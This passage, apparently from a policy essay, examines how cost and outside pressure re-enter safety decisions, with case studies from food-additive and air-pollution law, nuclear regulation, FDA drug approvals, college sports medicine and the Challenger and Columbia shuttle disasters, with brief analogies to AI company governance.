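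Congress soon faced the case of an additive that millions of people wanted. In March 1977 the FDA announced that it would ban saccharin because high doses had caused bladder tumours in rats. A person would have had to drink about 800 cans of diet soda a day to match the dose. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and many diabetics relied on it. That November, Congress suspended the ban for 18 months and required a warning label, so the exclusion lasted eight months when applied to a popular product. Congress kept renewing the suspension until scientists concluded that the tumours came from a process specific to rats, and in 2000 it dropped the label as well. Congress seems to have been right about saccharin, but it exempted the sweetener long before anyone knew that.

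The FDA also looked for flexibility within the law. In *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks*, Cooper, who was the FDA's chief lawyer in the late 1970s, describes how the agency gradually became more confident in quantitative risk assessment, which estimates how many people a substance would harm. In one early step, the FDA approved a dye called Green No. 5, which contained traces of a chemical that caused cancer in animals. It did so because tests of the dye as a whole had found no cancer, and an appeals court accepted this reasoning in 1984.

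In 1986 the agency went further and approved two dyes that did cause cancer in animals. A scientific panel had estimated the lifetime risk to a user at no more than one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and one in nine million for Red No. 19. The FDA admitted that a literal reading of the clause prohibited both, but said it had inherent authority to ignore trivial risks. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued.

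In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit ruled against the FDA "with some reluctance". It accepted that the risks were trivial. By the court's figures, even the riskier dye posed a ninth of the danger of eating one peanut with the permitted level of mould toxins every 250 days. The court also recognized that the ban could make people less safe, because a manufacturer might replace a dye that carried a tiny cancer risk with one more dangerous in some other way. But Congress had considered giving the FDA discretion over small risks and had refused. If the result was foolish, the court said, the agency should ask Congress to change the law.

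During the lawsuit, the FDA also tried to redefine "induce". A Justice Department brief sets out the argument that a substance posing only a trivial risk does not "induce" cancer within the meaning of the clause. The court rejected this too. The FDA's own notices had stated that both dyes induced cancer in animals, and the agency had worked to refute manufacturers who claimed otherwise, which made the new definition hard to believe. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

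The Delaney Clause also applied to some pesticide residues in processed food, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided in 1988 to tolerate those with negligible risks. An appeals court struck down the policy in 1992. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause and required a "reasonable certainty" of no harm instead. The bans on additives and colourings remained, although several newspapers reported that Congress had repealed the clause.

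Delay was harder to challenge than redefinition. In 1960 Congress let manufacturers keep using existing colourings for two and a half years while they tested them, and allowed extensions. In 1985 the FDA was still extending some of these provisional approvals to give people time to gather evidence. The D.C. Circuit let the extensions stand because the law permitted them as long as the testing continued in good faith and finished as soon as practicable.

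Red No. 3 had one of these provisional approvals, for cosmetics and medicines applied to the skin, and a permanent approval for food and medicines that people swallow. The FDA ended the provisional approval in 1990 because the dye had caused thyroid tumours in rats. It said it would withdraw the permanent approval too, but left it in place for 35 years, so the dye stayed legal in food while it was banned in lipstick. Consumer groups petitioned the agency in 2022, and in January 2025 it withdrew the approval, giving food makers two years to comply and drug makers three. The agency said that the tumours came from a process that doesn't occur in humans, but that the clause required the ban anyway.

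### Air standards set without regard to cost

Section 109 of the Clean Air Act, passed in 1970, requires the EPA to set limits on common pollutants at the level needed to protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". The section doesn't mention cost, but industry groups argued for years that the agency should consider it. The D.C. Circuit disagreed in 1980, and so did a unanimous Supreme Court in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001). Justice Scalia wrote that Congress would not have hidden such an important power in vague words about public health.

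The ruling did not require perfectly clean air. Justice Breyer pointed out in a separate opinion that the EPA need not remove every risk, however slight. The D.C. Circuit had taken a similar view of another part of the act in 1987, when it held that the agency must decide which risks are acceptable "in the world in which we live".

Cost could influence that judgement without anyone being able to prove it. Scientists have found no level of ozone, the main ingredient of smog, below which it is clearly harmless to everyone. In 2008 the EPA's outside scientific advisers unanimously recommended a limit between 60 and 70 parts per billion. Stephen Johnson, who ran the agency, chose 75. He said he had not considered cost, and on the same day he urged Congress to let the agency do so. A court upheld the limit for public health in 2013 because the evidence about lower levels was uncertain enough to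 leave him a choice.

Johnson also knew what a stricter limit would cost, because presidents of both parties have required agencies to estimate the cost of major rules, even when the agency may not consider cost in setting them. An EPA administrator has much the same task as the judges in the experiment, because she must disregard a cost estimate from her own staff.

Cost re-entered the decision most clearly in 2011. The EPA had proposed tightening the limit to between 60 and 70, at an estimated cost of $19 billion to $90 billion a year. That September, President Obama asked the agency to withdraw the rule, citing the importance of reducing regulatory burdens while the economy recovered and the review of the standard already due in 2013. Under *Whitman*, the EPA could not have cited regulatory burdens as a reason for choosing a weaker limit. But Obama was deciding when to act, not what the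 limit should be, and withdrawing the draft left no new standard for a court to strike down.

The delay lasted four years. The act requires a review every five years, and after environmental groups sued over a missed deadline, a court ordered the EPA to finish by October 2015. The agency set the limit at 70, the top of the range its advisers had recommended in 2008, and kept it there in 2020. In 2023 it replaced a reconsideration of the 2020 decision with a new full review, which left the limit unchanged. The bar on considering cost has lasted more than half a century.

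### Adequate protection at nuclear plants

American law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to ensure "adequate protection" of the public. In 1985 the commission adopted a rule that relied heavily on comparing costs with benefits to decide when existing plants must install new safety equipment. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged the rule.

In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), the D.C. Circuit held that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires or enforces that level, but may consider it when deciding whether to demand more safety than that. The court struck down the commission's rule because it did not separate these two decisions. Under the version the commission rewrote in 1988, plants must make any change needed for adequate protection, whatever it costs. Before requiring a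 change beyond that, the commission must find that it would substantially increase safety and that the increase justifies the cost. The court upheld the new version in 1989.

This sets a safety floor and allows the commission to openly weigh cost against safety above it. Its weakness is that the commission has never defined adequate protection numerically, and generally presumes that a plant that meets its regulations provides it. Whether cost counts therefore depends on whether the commissioners judge that a safety measure is needed for adequate protection.

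This affected how the commission responded to the Fukushima disaster in Japan. In 2012 it ordered American plants to prepare for losing all power, with portable equipment to keep the reactors cool. It classed the order as necessary for adequate protection, so cost did not count. Its staff also recommended filters on the emergency vents of reactors similar to those at Fukushima, to trap radioactive material in a severe accident. The staff treated the filters as an improvement beyond adequate protection, so they had to justify the cost. By their own figures, the measurable benefits were less than the cost, but they argued that benefits they could not measure made up the difference. In 2013 the commissioners required stronger vents but not filters, and in 2015 they dropped the idea of a filter rule.

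That outcome may have been reasonable, because severe accidents are rare and the stronger vents reduce some of the danger. The commission also reached it openly, with the cost estimates on the record. But if the commissioners had decided that adequate protection required filters, those estimates would have been irrelevant.

### Which exclusions lasted

None of the three exclusions has disappeared from the law. Cost returned by five routes, and courts could block only some of them.

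| Route | Example | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Saccharin in 1977, pesticide residues in 1996 | They had nothing to enforce once Congress had changed the law |
| Redefinition | The new meaning of "induce cancer", and the impurity in Green No. 5 | Rejected the first and accepted the second |
| Choice among uncertain estimates | The ozone limit of 2008 | Upheld the limit for public health |
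| Timing | Provisional colourings, and the ozone draft withdrawn in 2011 | Accepted the extensions for colourings, and later set a deadline for ozone |
| Non-enforcement | Red No. 3 in food from 1990 to 2025 | Never ruled on it, since the agency acted on a petition |

The air and nuclear rules probably lasted partly because cost could still influence other decisions. The EPA may not consider cost when it sets a limit, but states may consider it when they choose how to meet the limit, and in 1990 Congress gave the smoggiest areas up to 20 years to comply. The nuclear commission can weigh cost once a plant is adequately safe. People who objected to the expense could therefore argue about methods, deadlines and extra equipment without attacking the exclusion of cost. Under the Delaney Clause, by contrast, a substance was either legal or banned, so anyone who wanted to keep a useful one had to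 get around the clause or change it.

Lawsuits by outsiders also mattered. Public Citizen, the Union of Concerned Scientists and several environmental groups took agencies to court, where the agencies had to defend their written reasons. The FDA lost the dye case largely because it had already put in writing findings that conflicted with the answer it later needed. This fits the suggestion that judges are better at ignoring forbidden evidence when a higher court may review their work. OpenAI's mission-only duty has weaker support, since enforcement depends mainly on two attorneys general and neither state's text requires the directors to publish their reasons for a launch.

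Courts helped much less when an agency did nothing. The ozone delay ended after four years because the law set a date for the next review and let people sue when the agency missed it. Red No. 3 in food had no such deadline, and the delay lasted until someone filed a petition.

The exclusions also held up better when few people missed the banned products. In the hearings on the colouring law, Delaney told his colleagues that colourings had no value "except so-called eye appeal", and several legislators agreed that the public could do without the dangerous ones. They were mostly right, and the ban on dangerous colourings has survived for more than 60 years. But millions of people used saccharin every day, and Congress suspended the ban on it before it took effect.

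The drawbacks of an exclusion can also grow after people have agreed to it. When Congress passed the first Delaney Clause in 1958, scientists knew of only four substances that caused cancer in humans. By 1978 they knew of 37, and of more than 500 that caused it in animals. Chemists had also learned to detect much smaller traces in food. The clause's wording had not changed, but it could now ban far more products than its drafters had expected, many of them for risks that nobody could have measured in 1958.

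## Overridden objections in medicine

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must show the FDA that it is safe and effective. FDA scientists review the evidence and recommend a decision, often after a committee of outside experts has voted in public. A senior official then makes the decision, and may disagree with both the scientists and the committee.

The official may weigh a drug's benefits to patients against its risks, so the test is broader than a safety-only rule. But it excludes the manufacturer's finances and pressure from Congress, just as the laws on air pollution and food additives exclude cost. An objection that a drug doesn't work is also partly about safety, because patients who take a useless drug risk side effects without any benefit.

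### Eteplirsen

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy make almost none of a protein called dystrophin, which protects muscle cells. Their muscles waste away, and many of the boys die young. In 2015 the company Sarepta applied to sell eteplirsen, a drug meant to help about 13% of patients produce a shortened form of the protein. No treatment specifically for the disease was then on the American market.

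Sarepta had little evidence that patients moved better, so the FDA considered accelerated approval. This lets the agency approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a laboratory measurement, if that effect is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit. Everyone at the agency agreed that dystrophin was the right thing to measure, but they disagreed about whether eteplirsen produced enough of it.

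According to Borio's *Summary Review* (2016), written when she was the FDA's acting chief scientist, the only placebo-controlled trial had 12 patients, and the drug did not improve how far they could walk in six minutes. In a later study, dystrophin rose by an average of 0.22% to 0.32% of the normal level, depending on how the company treated readings too low to measure. Ellis Unger, who headed the office responsible for the application, thought this increase might help some patients but wasn't reasonably likely to. His review team unanimously opposed approval, and the outside committee voted 7–6 against accelerated approval.

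Janet Woodcock, the director of the FDA's drug centre, overruled them in July 2016. She argued that even small increases in dystrophin probably matter, and that the agency should accept more uncertainty when a disease is rare and devastating. She had reminded the committee that rejecting a drug that works is also a mistake, and that patients bear most of the consequences. People make a similar argument against delaying useful AI, but Woodcock had better grounds because boys with the disease don't regain the muscle they lose while waiting.

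Woodcock also told an internal review board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized" and that without approval it would lack the money to keep studying eteplirsen and similar drugs. The legal test does not include a company's finances. The FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, said Woodcock's remark "troubled" him, according to BioPharma Dive. After asking her about it, he concluded that she had based her decision entirely on the scientific evidence.

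Califf had no way to verify this. Borio describes Woodcock's written decision as relying on scientific arguments, so a reviewer who struck out every line about money, as Adams's account of exclusion suggests, would have had little to remove. Even Woodcock may not have known whether those arguments would have persuaded her if Sarepta had been rich.

The way she reached the decision did more obvious damage. She told the board she had been leaning towards approval as early as 2014. On 4 May 2016 she told her staff that she intended to approve the drug, before seeing even drafts of their final reviews. When she circulated her own draft in July, most of the reviewers saw no point in criticising it. One, who knew the research she cited very well, kept quiet because he thought she had already decided. The board feared that her actions had "chilled scientific debate", so she may have decided with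 less information than her staff could have given her.

Woodcock also left herself room to interpret the evidence after seeing it. In June she wrote to Sarepta that she expected to approve the drug within four business days if new data showed a "meaningful increase" in dystrophin. She and Unger then disagreed about whether the increase was meaningful. The results delayed the decision, and she acknowledged that they were disappointing, but she still approved the drug. If she had named a figure in June, everyone could have seen in July whether Sarepta had reached it.

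Unger appealed, but the appeal process covered only whether the drug centre had considered the evidence and given him a fair hearing. The board concluded that it had, but also found that only Woodcock, who had "resolved the conflict in her own favor", had reviewed his scientific objection. It urged Califf to review the science himself or convene a panel of experts. Borio added her own view that the data did not support approval.

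Califf deferred to Woodcock, saying he would overrule her only if the available data could not support her decision. He later said he didn't think a political appointee should make decisions about individual products, according to BioCentury's *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision* (2016). That is a sensible protection against political pressure, but it meant that nobody independent of the dispute ruled on the objection. According to BioSpace's *This Is Why Woodcock OKed Sarepta’s DMD Drug*, Unger wrote to Califf that the approval was "simply a judgment call".

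Later evidence has not settled who was right. The trial meant to confirm eteplirsen's benefit started in July 2020, according to the registry entry *A Study to Compare Safety and Efficacy of High Doses of Eteplirsen*. DataLookout, which tracks changes to the registry, lists it as finishing in September 2026, ten years after the approval.

Sarepta tested two similar drugs for patients with other mutations in a trial of 225 boys. Sarepta Therapeutics' *Sarepta Provides Regulatory Update on AMONDYS 45® and VYONDYS 53®* (2026) reported that after 96 weeks, treated patients did not climb stairs significantly faster than those on placebo. The company got a borderline result by excluding 23 patients who were first tested during the pandemic. Excluding them may be fair, but a company that can choose whom to exclude after seeing the results will often find a more favourable analysis.

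Fierce Biotech's *Sarepta pushes for full approval of Duchenne drugs* noted that the FDA can withdraw a drug that fails such a trial. The agency has instead accepted Sarepta's application for full approval of the two drugs and will decide by 28 February 2027. The failed trial counts somewhat against eteplirsen, which works the same way. The side effects in that trial were mostly mild, so the main harm from Woodcock's override may be that patients have spent a decade taking a drug without knowing whether it helps.

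### Elevidys

Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, uses a virus to carry a gene for shortened dystrophin into the muscles. Patients receive it once, and doctors cannot remove it. The antibodies it provokes may also prevent patients from later receiving a better gene therapy of the same type.

In 2023 the FDA's clinical, statistical and pharmacology teams all recommended rejecting the gene therapy Elevidys, according to Citeline's *Sarepta’s Elevidys*. In a placebo-controlled trial of 41 boys, the treated group as a whole had not clearly benefited. An outside committee nevertheless voted 8–6 in favour of accelerated approval, after families showed videos of children who seemed to have improved. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies, had pushed for the committee meeting after learning that the agency's scientists were leaning towards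 rejection, according to a Stat report cited by BioPharma Dive.

Marks overruled the reviewers, but only for four- and five-year-olds who could walk. In his *Center Director Decisional Memo* (2023), he pointed out that treated boys of that age had improved by an average of 4.3 points on a movement scale, compared with 1.9 points on placebo. He argued for considering them separately because boys with the disease often begin to decline at about six. However, the researchers had not planned to test this age group separately, and only eight boys in it received the treatment. If researchers divide a disappointing trial into enough groups, one of them will often look good by chance.

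The FDA could then check his judgement against a larger trial, with 125 boys aged four to seven. Treated boys did 0.65 points better than those on placebo. If Elevidys did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in four. Among four- and five-year-olds, the difference was 1.32 points, about half of what the first trial had found, and could also easily have been due to chance.

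Marks responded in 2024 by widening the approval. In his second *Center Director Decisional Memo*, he acknowledged that the trial had missed its main goal but found other results compelling. Treated boys had improved by 0.64 seconds more than boys on placebo in getting up from the floor, and by 0.42 seconds more in covering ten metres. Sarepta had chosen these measures in advance, and the FDA had accepted the first as the main measure in a trial of another Duchenne drug. Such results are better evidence than those from an unplanned subgroup, though researchers usually treat them cautiously when the main result fails.

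Marks gave the treatment full approval for patients aged four and over who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not. Three review teams and two top officials had recommended rejection, BioPharma Dive reported. According to MedCity News, the reviewers objected that the evidence did not show a benefit for walking patients of any age, and that the randomised trials had included no patients who could not walk. The FDA's clinical review, quoted by Public Citizen, described Marks as "overriding" the objections.

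Marks based the extension partly on eight patients who could not walk, and acknowledged that safety data for this group were limited. Even if a treatment killed one patient in 50, a group of eight would have an 85% chance of seeing no deaths. The dose also rises with body weight, so a teenager weighing 60 kilograms would receive nearly three times as much of the virus as the average boy in the main trial, who weighed about 22 kilograms.

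Two patients died in March and June 2025 after receiving Elevidys, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta secures early 2027 FDA decision for Duchenne drugs*. Both were teenagers who could not walk, and both died of acute liver failure. Sarepta stopped supplying the treatment to patients who cannot walk, and in November 2025 the FDA withdrew approval for this group and added its strongest warning about liver damage. Sarepta is now testing another drug that might protect the liver, hoping to offer Elevidys to these patients again (Sarepta Therapeutics, 2026). It still sells Elevidys for patients who can walk, and reported $83.5 million in revenue from it in the third quarter of 2026.

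The reviewers did not foresee these deaths. They agreed with Marks about the treatment's safety but disagreed about whether it worked. Still, if Marks had accepted their objection, patients who could not walk would have received Elevidys mainly in trials, and fewer people would have been at risk before doctors recognised the danger.

### Aducanumab

In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease made by Biogen. The company had stopped two identical large trials in 2019 because an early analysis predicted that they would fail. More complete data showed that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo. The other trial showed no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA's outside advisory committee voted on whether the trial with the favorable result could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one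 was uncertain and none voted yes. An FDA statistician had also objected.

The agency then approved the drug on a different basis. Aducanumab removes amyloid plaques, clumps of protein in the brain, and officials decided that this was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. They had not asked the committee about that argument, and a senior official had said at the meeting that they were not using amyloid as a substitute for evidence that the drug worked. Three committee members resigned in protest. In 2022, congressional investigators called the approval process "rife with irregularities" and criticised the agency for working unusually closely with Biogen.

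When regulators change the basis for a decision after a product has failed the original test, it is hard to distinguish this from lowering the standard. Even so, the officials' scientific judgement looks better now than it did in 2021. Two later drugs that remove amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, modestly slowed patients' decline in large trials, though doctors disagree about whether patients would notice the difference. Nobody will know whether aducanumab also slows decline, because Biogen abandoned it in 2024, citing business priorities, and ended the trial meant to confirm its benefit.

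About four in ten patients on the high dose of aducanumab had brain swelling or small bleeds on scans, mostly without symptoms. The FDA's override exposed few people outside trials to this risk, because Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, makes its own decisions about what to pay for. In 2022 it limited coverage of the drug to patients in approved studies.

### How often the agency departs from its advisers

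When the FDA disagrees with its advisory committees, it is usually more cautious than they are. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions, 2008–2015*, found that the agency departed from 22% of recommendations and was more restrictive than the committee in about three quarters of those cases. By those figures, it was more permissive than its advisers on only about one recommendation in 18.

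These numbers don't show how often senior officials overrule their own staff. The committee and the reviewers both opposed eteplirsen, but in 2023 the committee supported Elevidys and the reviewers opposed it. Zhang and colleagues would count the eteplirsen approval as a disagreement with the committee and the Elevidys approval as an agreement, though officials overruled the reviewers both times. An AI company that reported only how often it followed its outside advisers could hide internal overrides in the same way.

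### Approvals just before a deadline

Pressure can also affect a decision when no one is overruled. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to fund FDA reviews, and the agency has aimed to finish most of those reviews by fixed deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time.

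Drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn by the manufacturer for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal estimate is very imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8.

FDA staff replied that some of the data were wrong and that the differences were no longer statistically significant after corrections. Carpenter and colleagues corrected errors, repeated their analysis and said the pattern remained. Because so few drugs had safety problems, reclassifying a handful could change the result considerably. The study is therefore suggestive evidence that deadlines harm safety, and the size of the effect is uncertain.

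Difficult drugs might also take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, and many of those must have been difficult too. Reviewers about to miss a deadline may drop questions they would otherwise have pursued. The FDA can miss a deadline or refuse a drug, but both are unpleasant. A company with a public launch date has a similar problem.

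### A coach who may not object

American college sport has a rule much closer to a safety-only one. Team doctors and athletic trainers, who are health professionals, decide when an injured athlete can return. Coaches want their best players back, the players usually want to play, and the college often employs both the coach and the medical staff.

*Pressure on Sports Medicine Clinicians to Prematurely Return Collegiate Athletes to Play After Concussion* (Kroshus, Baugh and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 789 athletic trainers and 111 doctors. About 64% had felt pressure from athletes to clear them too early after a concussion, and 54% from coaches. Clinicians reported more pressure at colleges where the athletics department supervised the medical staff. The survey doesn't show how often clinicians gave in, and those who had experienced pressure may have been more likely to respond.

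In 2016 the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which governs most college sport, introduced a rule on independent medical care, starting with its richest conferences. The rule requires colleges to have an administrative structure that affirms the "unchallengeable autonomous authority" of team doctors and athletic trainers over medical care and return to play.

This rule specifies who decides without listing forbidden reasons. But it takes the decision from those who care most about the score and gives it to people whose professional duty is to the athlete's health, so in practice it should exclude most non-medical reasons for playing. A coach may still bench a healthy player for any reason, but may not send an injured one onto the field. The drawback is that an overcautious doctor can keep an athlete out for a season, and the coach cannot reverse the decision.

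The National Athletic Trainers' Association surveyed about 1,800 college athletic trainers in 2019. Only about half said their college followed the rule. About 58% said a coach or administrator had pressed them to make a decision that was not in an athlete's best interest. Nearly one in five said a coach had played an athlete whom medical staff had ruled out.

The two surveys had different questions and respondents, so they can't show whether pressure rose or fell after the rule. Neither measured injuries. The rule may have helped many clinicians refuse, even though others still faced pressure. It also makes some violations easy to see, since anyone can check whether an uncleared athlete played in a game.

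More than a third of the trainers in the 2019 survey also said coaches influenced the hiring and firing of medical staff. This suggests a weakness in how colleges apply the rule, since a coach who cannot challenge a doctor's decision can still help choose the next doctor. OpenAI's advisory group has a similar weakness because the company's leadership appoints its members.

### Leaving intensive care early

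In one case from hospitals, pressure changed decisions but did little measurable harm. Intensive care units have a limited number of beds, so crowding gives doctors a reason unrelated to a patient's condition to move that patient to an ordinary ward.

*Outcomes Among Patients Discharged From Busy Intensive Care Units* (Wagner, Gabler and colleagues, 2013) studied 200,730 patients who left 155 American units between 2001 and 2008. It measured the strain on each unit by how many patients it had, how many were newly admitted and how ill the patients were. Patients who left on the most strained days had spent about 6.3 hours less in intensive care than similar patients who left on the quietest days. Their odds of returning to intensive care within three days were about 1% higher. They were no more likely to die in hospital and no less likely to go home, and their total hospital stay was no longer.

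Patients were not randomly assigned to busy or quiet days, so the groups may have differed in undetected ways. An average could also hide serious harm to a few people. But with so many patients, a large increase in deaths would have been hard to miss. The most likely explanation is that doctors keep some patients in intensive care longer than necessary when beds are free, and choose the healthiest to leave first when beds are scarce.

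A doctor who considers a shortage of beds is still considering patients' health, because the bed one patient leaves may save another. An AI company that shortens its tests to launch before a rival usually can't claim that launching sooner protects people. The study shows that outside pressure sometimes removes unnecessary caution, but not that commercial pressure does.

### When an override does damage

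Reviewers made much the same objection to eteplirsen and Elevidys, which was that Sarepta had not shown that either drug worked. The consequences differed largely because patients can stop eteplirsen, a weekly infusion that appears to be fairly safe, whereas nobody can reverse a dose of Elevidys. The 2024 decision also extended Elevidys to patients whom the randomised trials had not included. Overriding an objection is especially dangerous when the decision is irreversible and goes beyond what anyone has tested.

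An AI company that publishes a model's weights despite an objection takes a similar risk. Giving 50 vetted customers access despite the same objection may be just as poorly reasoned, but it exposes fewer people and leaves time to correct the mistake.

How quickly a mistake becomes visible also matters. A patient who leaves intensive care too early usually gets worse within days, while nurses are still watching. Eteplirsen's approval rested on Woodcock's judgement for ten years, until the drug's confirmatory trial finished in 2026. A promise to collect evidence after a release is therefore a weak safeguard unless it has a deadline and a consequence for missing it.

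Outcomes are a poor guide to whether an override was justified. Marks's reviewers turned out to be right to resist wider use, but not because they had predicted liver failure. The lack of a known disaster with eteplirsen doesn't show that Woodcock was right. People investigate bad outcomes more often than good ones, so the best-known overrides are not a representative sample.

Some of the damage may appear only in later decisions. One colleague said that at least two members of the eteplirsen team had left or were leaving the FDA after the dispute because of the way the agency had reached its decision and the outside pressure. Others had stopped commenting because they thought it was pointless. If staff learn from one override that objecting is useless, the official who makes the next decision may hear no objections and wrongly conclude that everyone agrees.

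## Overridden objections in spaceflight and aviation

Before a space shuttle could fly, every contractor and manager responsible for part of it had to certify in writing that the part was ready. After a fatal accident, investigators could question those people in public. Spaceflight therefore offers unusually full accounts of how people overrode safety objections, including what they said to each other at the time.

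### The night before Challenger

The shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments. At ignition, a ring had to press into a widening gap within a fraction of a second, or hot gas would escape. Each joint had a second ring behind the first, but from 1982 NASA classed the joints as having no reliable backup.

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, learned that Challenger would probably launch the next morning at about 26°F (−3°C). The rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints hardened in the cold, which Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On the coldest earlier flight, a year before, the rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and gas had blown past some of them and left jet-black soot.

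The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the evening from testimony. In a first call, Thiokol suggested delaying the launch until noon or the afternoon. In a second call at 8:45 p.m., its head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch either.

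NASA's managers challenged Thiokol's recommendation not to launch. George Hardy said he was appalled by it but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the shuttle might not fly until April under that rule.

Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the break lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson again argued for waiting, using photographs and a sketch, and each stopped when he saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then said they had to make a management decision. He told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers. At about 11 p.m., Kilminster read NASA a list of reasons for launching.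 A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept objecting after the call. He told NASA's managers that he wouldn't want to explain this launch to a board of inquiry. They replied that it was not his concern and that they would pass his worries on. Around midnight, Mulloy and his superior phoned the manager of the shuttle programme about the booster recovery ships but did not mention the O-rings. That manager, the launch director and two other senior officials later testified that they had never heard of Thiokol's objection. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

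Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its boosters were ready. Boisjoly testified that the engineers instead had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that night that they were not. Lund remembered it the same way, and admitted that his team could not prove the motor would fail. This reversal of the burden of proof largely decided the outcome, because nobody had data from a launch that cold. Normally that lack of data would have been a reason to wait, but here it counted in favor of launching.

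Thiokol's engineers had nothing to gain from a stricter limit. They proposed one because the forecast was outside all previous experience. Mulloy's complaint about a last-minute rule sounds reasonable, since people who rewrite a standard in launch week often do so to get the answer they want, but it matters whether they make the standard stricter or looser.

Their case was also stronger than they knew. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he couldn't, and someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. The managers were looking only at flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear pattern. The Presidential Commission added the undamaged flights:

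| Temperature of the O-rings | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about one in 300. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had made this comparison before the launch.

### Gradual acceptance or plain pressure

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at NASA's urging, "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also criticised earlier decisions. After a flight in April 1985 on which one ring never sealed, Mulloy imposed a formal launch constraint on the boosters, then waived it for six launches in a row. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, because after each safe return managers thought they could lower their standards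 a little.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger disaster as a case of organisational misconduct, but concluded in a 1996 book that it was a mistake. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes how she changed her mind while working through NASA's records. She attributes the mistake to the "normalization of deviance", in which repeated small departures from what people expected come to seem acceptable.

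The designers had expected no erosion of the O-rings. When it appeared, engineers treated it as a warning, analysed it and found reasons to tolerate it. In 1984 they calculated that erosion could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a test ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing, so NASA called the risk acceptable. In 1985 a ring lost 0.171 inches. NASA blamed the procedure for checking leaks, changed it and kept flying, treating each safe flight as a precedent for the next. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had produced many of these analyses themselves.

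Vaughan adds that this continued because engineers regarded compromises between safety, cost and schedule as an ordinary part of their job, and because the organisation's structure hid how serious the problem was. A day of argument at the lowest level of review shrank to ten minutes and two pages at the top.

She also found innocent explanations for some evidence that looked damning. At NASA, a waiver was a signed record that a problem had received an extra review, and the phrase "acceptable risk" appeared in the paperwork for parts throughout the shuttle. Schedule pressure had not prevented delays, either. NASA had already postponed Challenger's launch three times, and the booster engineers had once caused a two-month delay.

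Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review of Vaughan's book, argues that the word "mistake" hides a series of choices. NASA had weakened its own safety staff. It had picked Thiokol's booster although the design ranked last of four on engineering. Nothing required a launch that morning, and nobody told the crew about the engineers' warning. Managers followed the rules when they kept the argument from their superiors, and Allinson thinks they should have broken them. Boisjoly made a similar complaint after reading Vaughan's draft: "You make us sound like puppets."

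Allinson also accuses Vaughan of treating the disaster as inevitable, but according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan considers it preventable.

Vaughan explains well why the shuttle was still flying with eroding seals in 1986, but she is less convincing about the evening before the launch. The contractor recommended against launching, then reversed itself within about two hours of NASA, its customer, expressing displeasure. Mason denied that NASA's remarks had much effect on him. But Lund, the one who changed his recommendation, said that Hardy's reaction made him wonder what he had missed.

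A safety rule needs to allow for both explanations. A ban on considering the schedule could restrain a manager who knows he is trading safety for a launch date, but not one who believes the risk is acceptable because the last ten flights returned safely.

### Columbia and an independent authority

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Foam had fallen on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and NASA's managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but the managers did not obtain them. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

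The accident board found that engineers had once again had to prove that there was danger. It also objected that the managers who approved exceptions to NASA's technical requirements were responsible for the shuttle's cost and schedule. The board recommended an independent technical authority, a group of engineers who would be responsible for the requirements and decide on every exception. NASA headquarters would fund the group directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

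This rule about who decides would have changed Mulloy's position in 1985, when he both imposed the launch constraint and waived it. NASA created such an authority under its chief engineer, then reorganised it so that engineering and safety officials could each take an objection to the agency's administrator, who kept the final decision.

### A formal no-go in 2006

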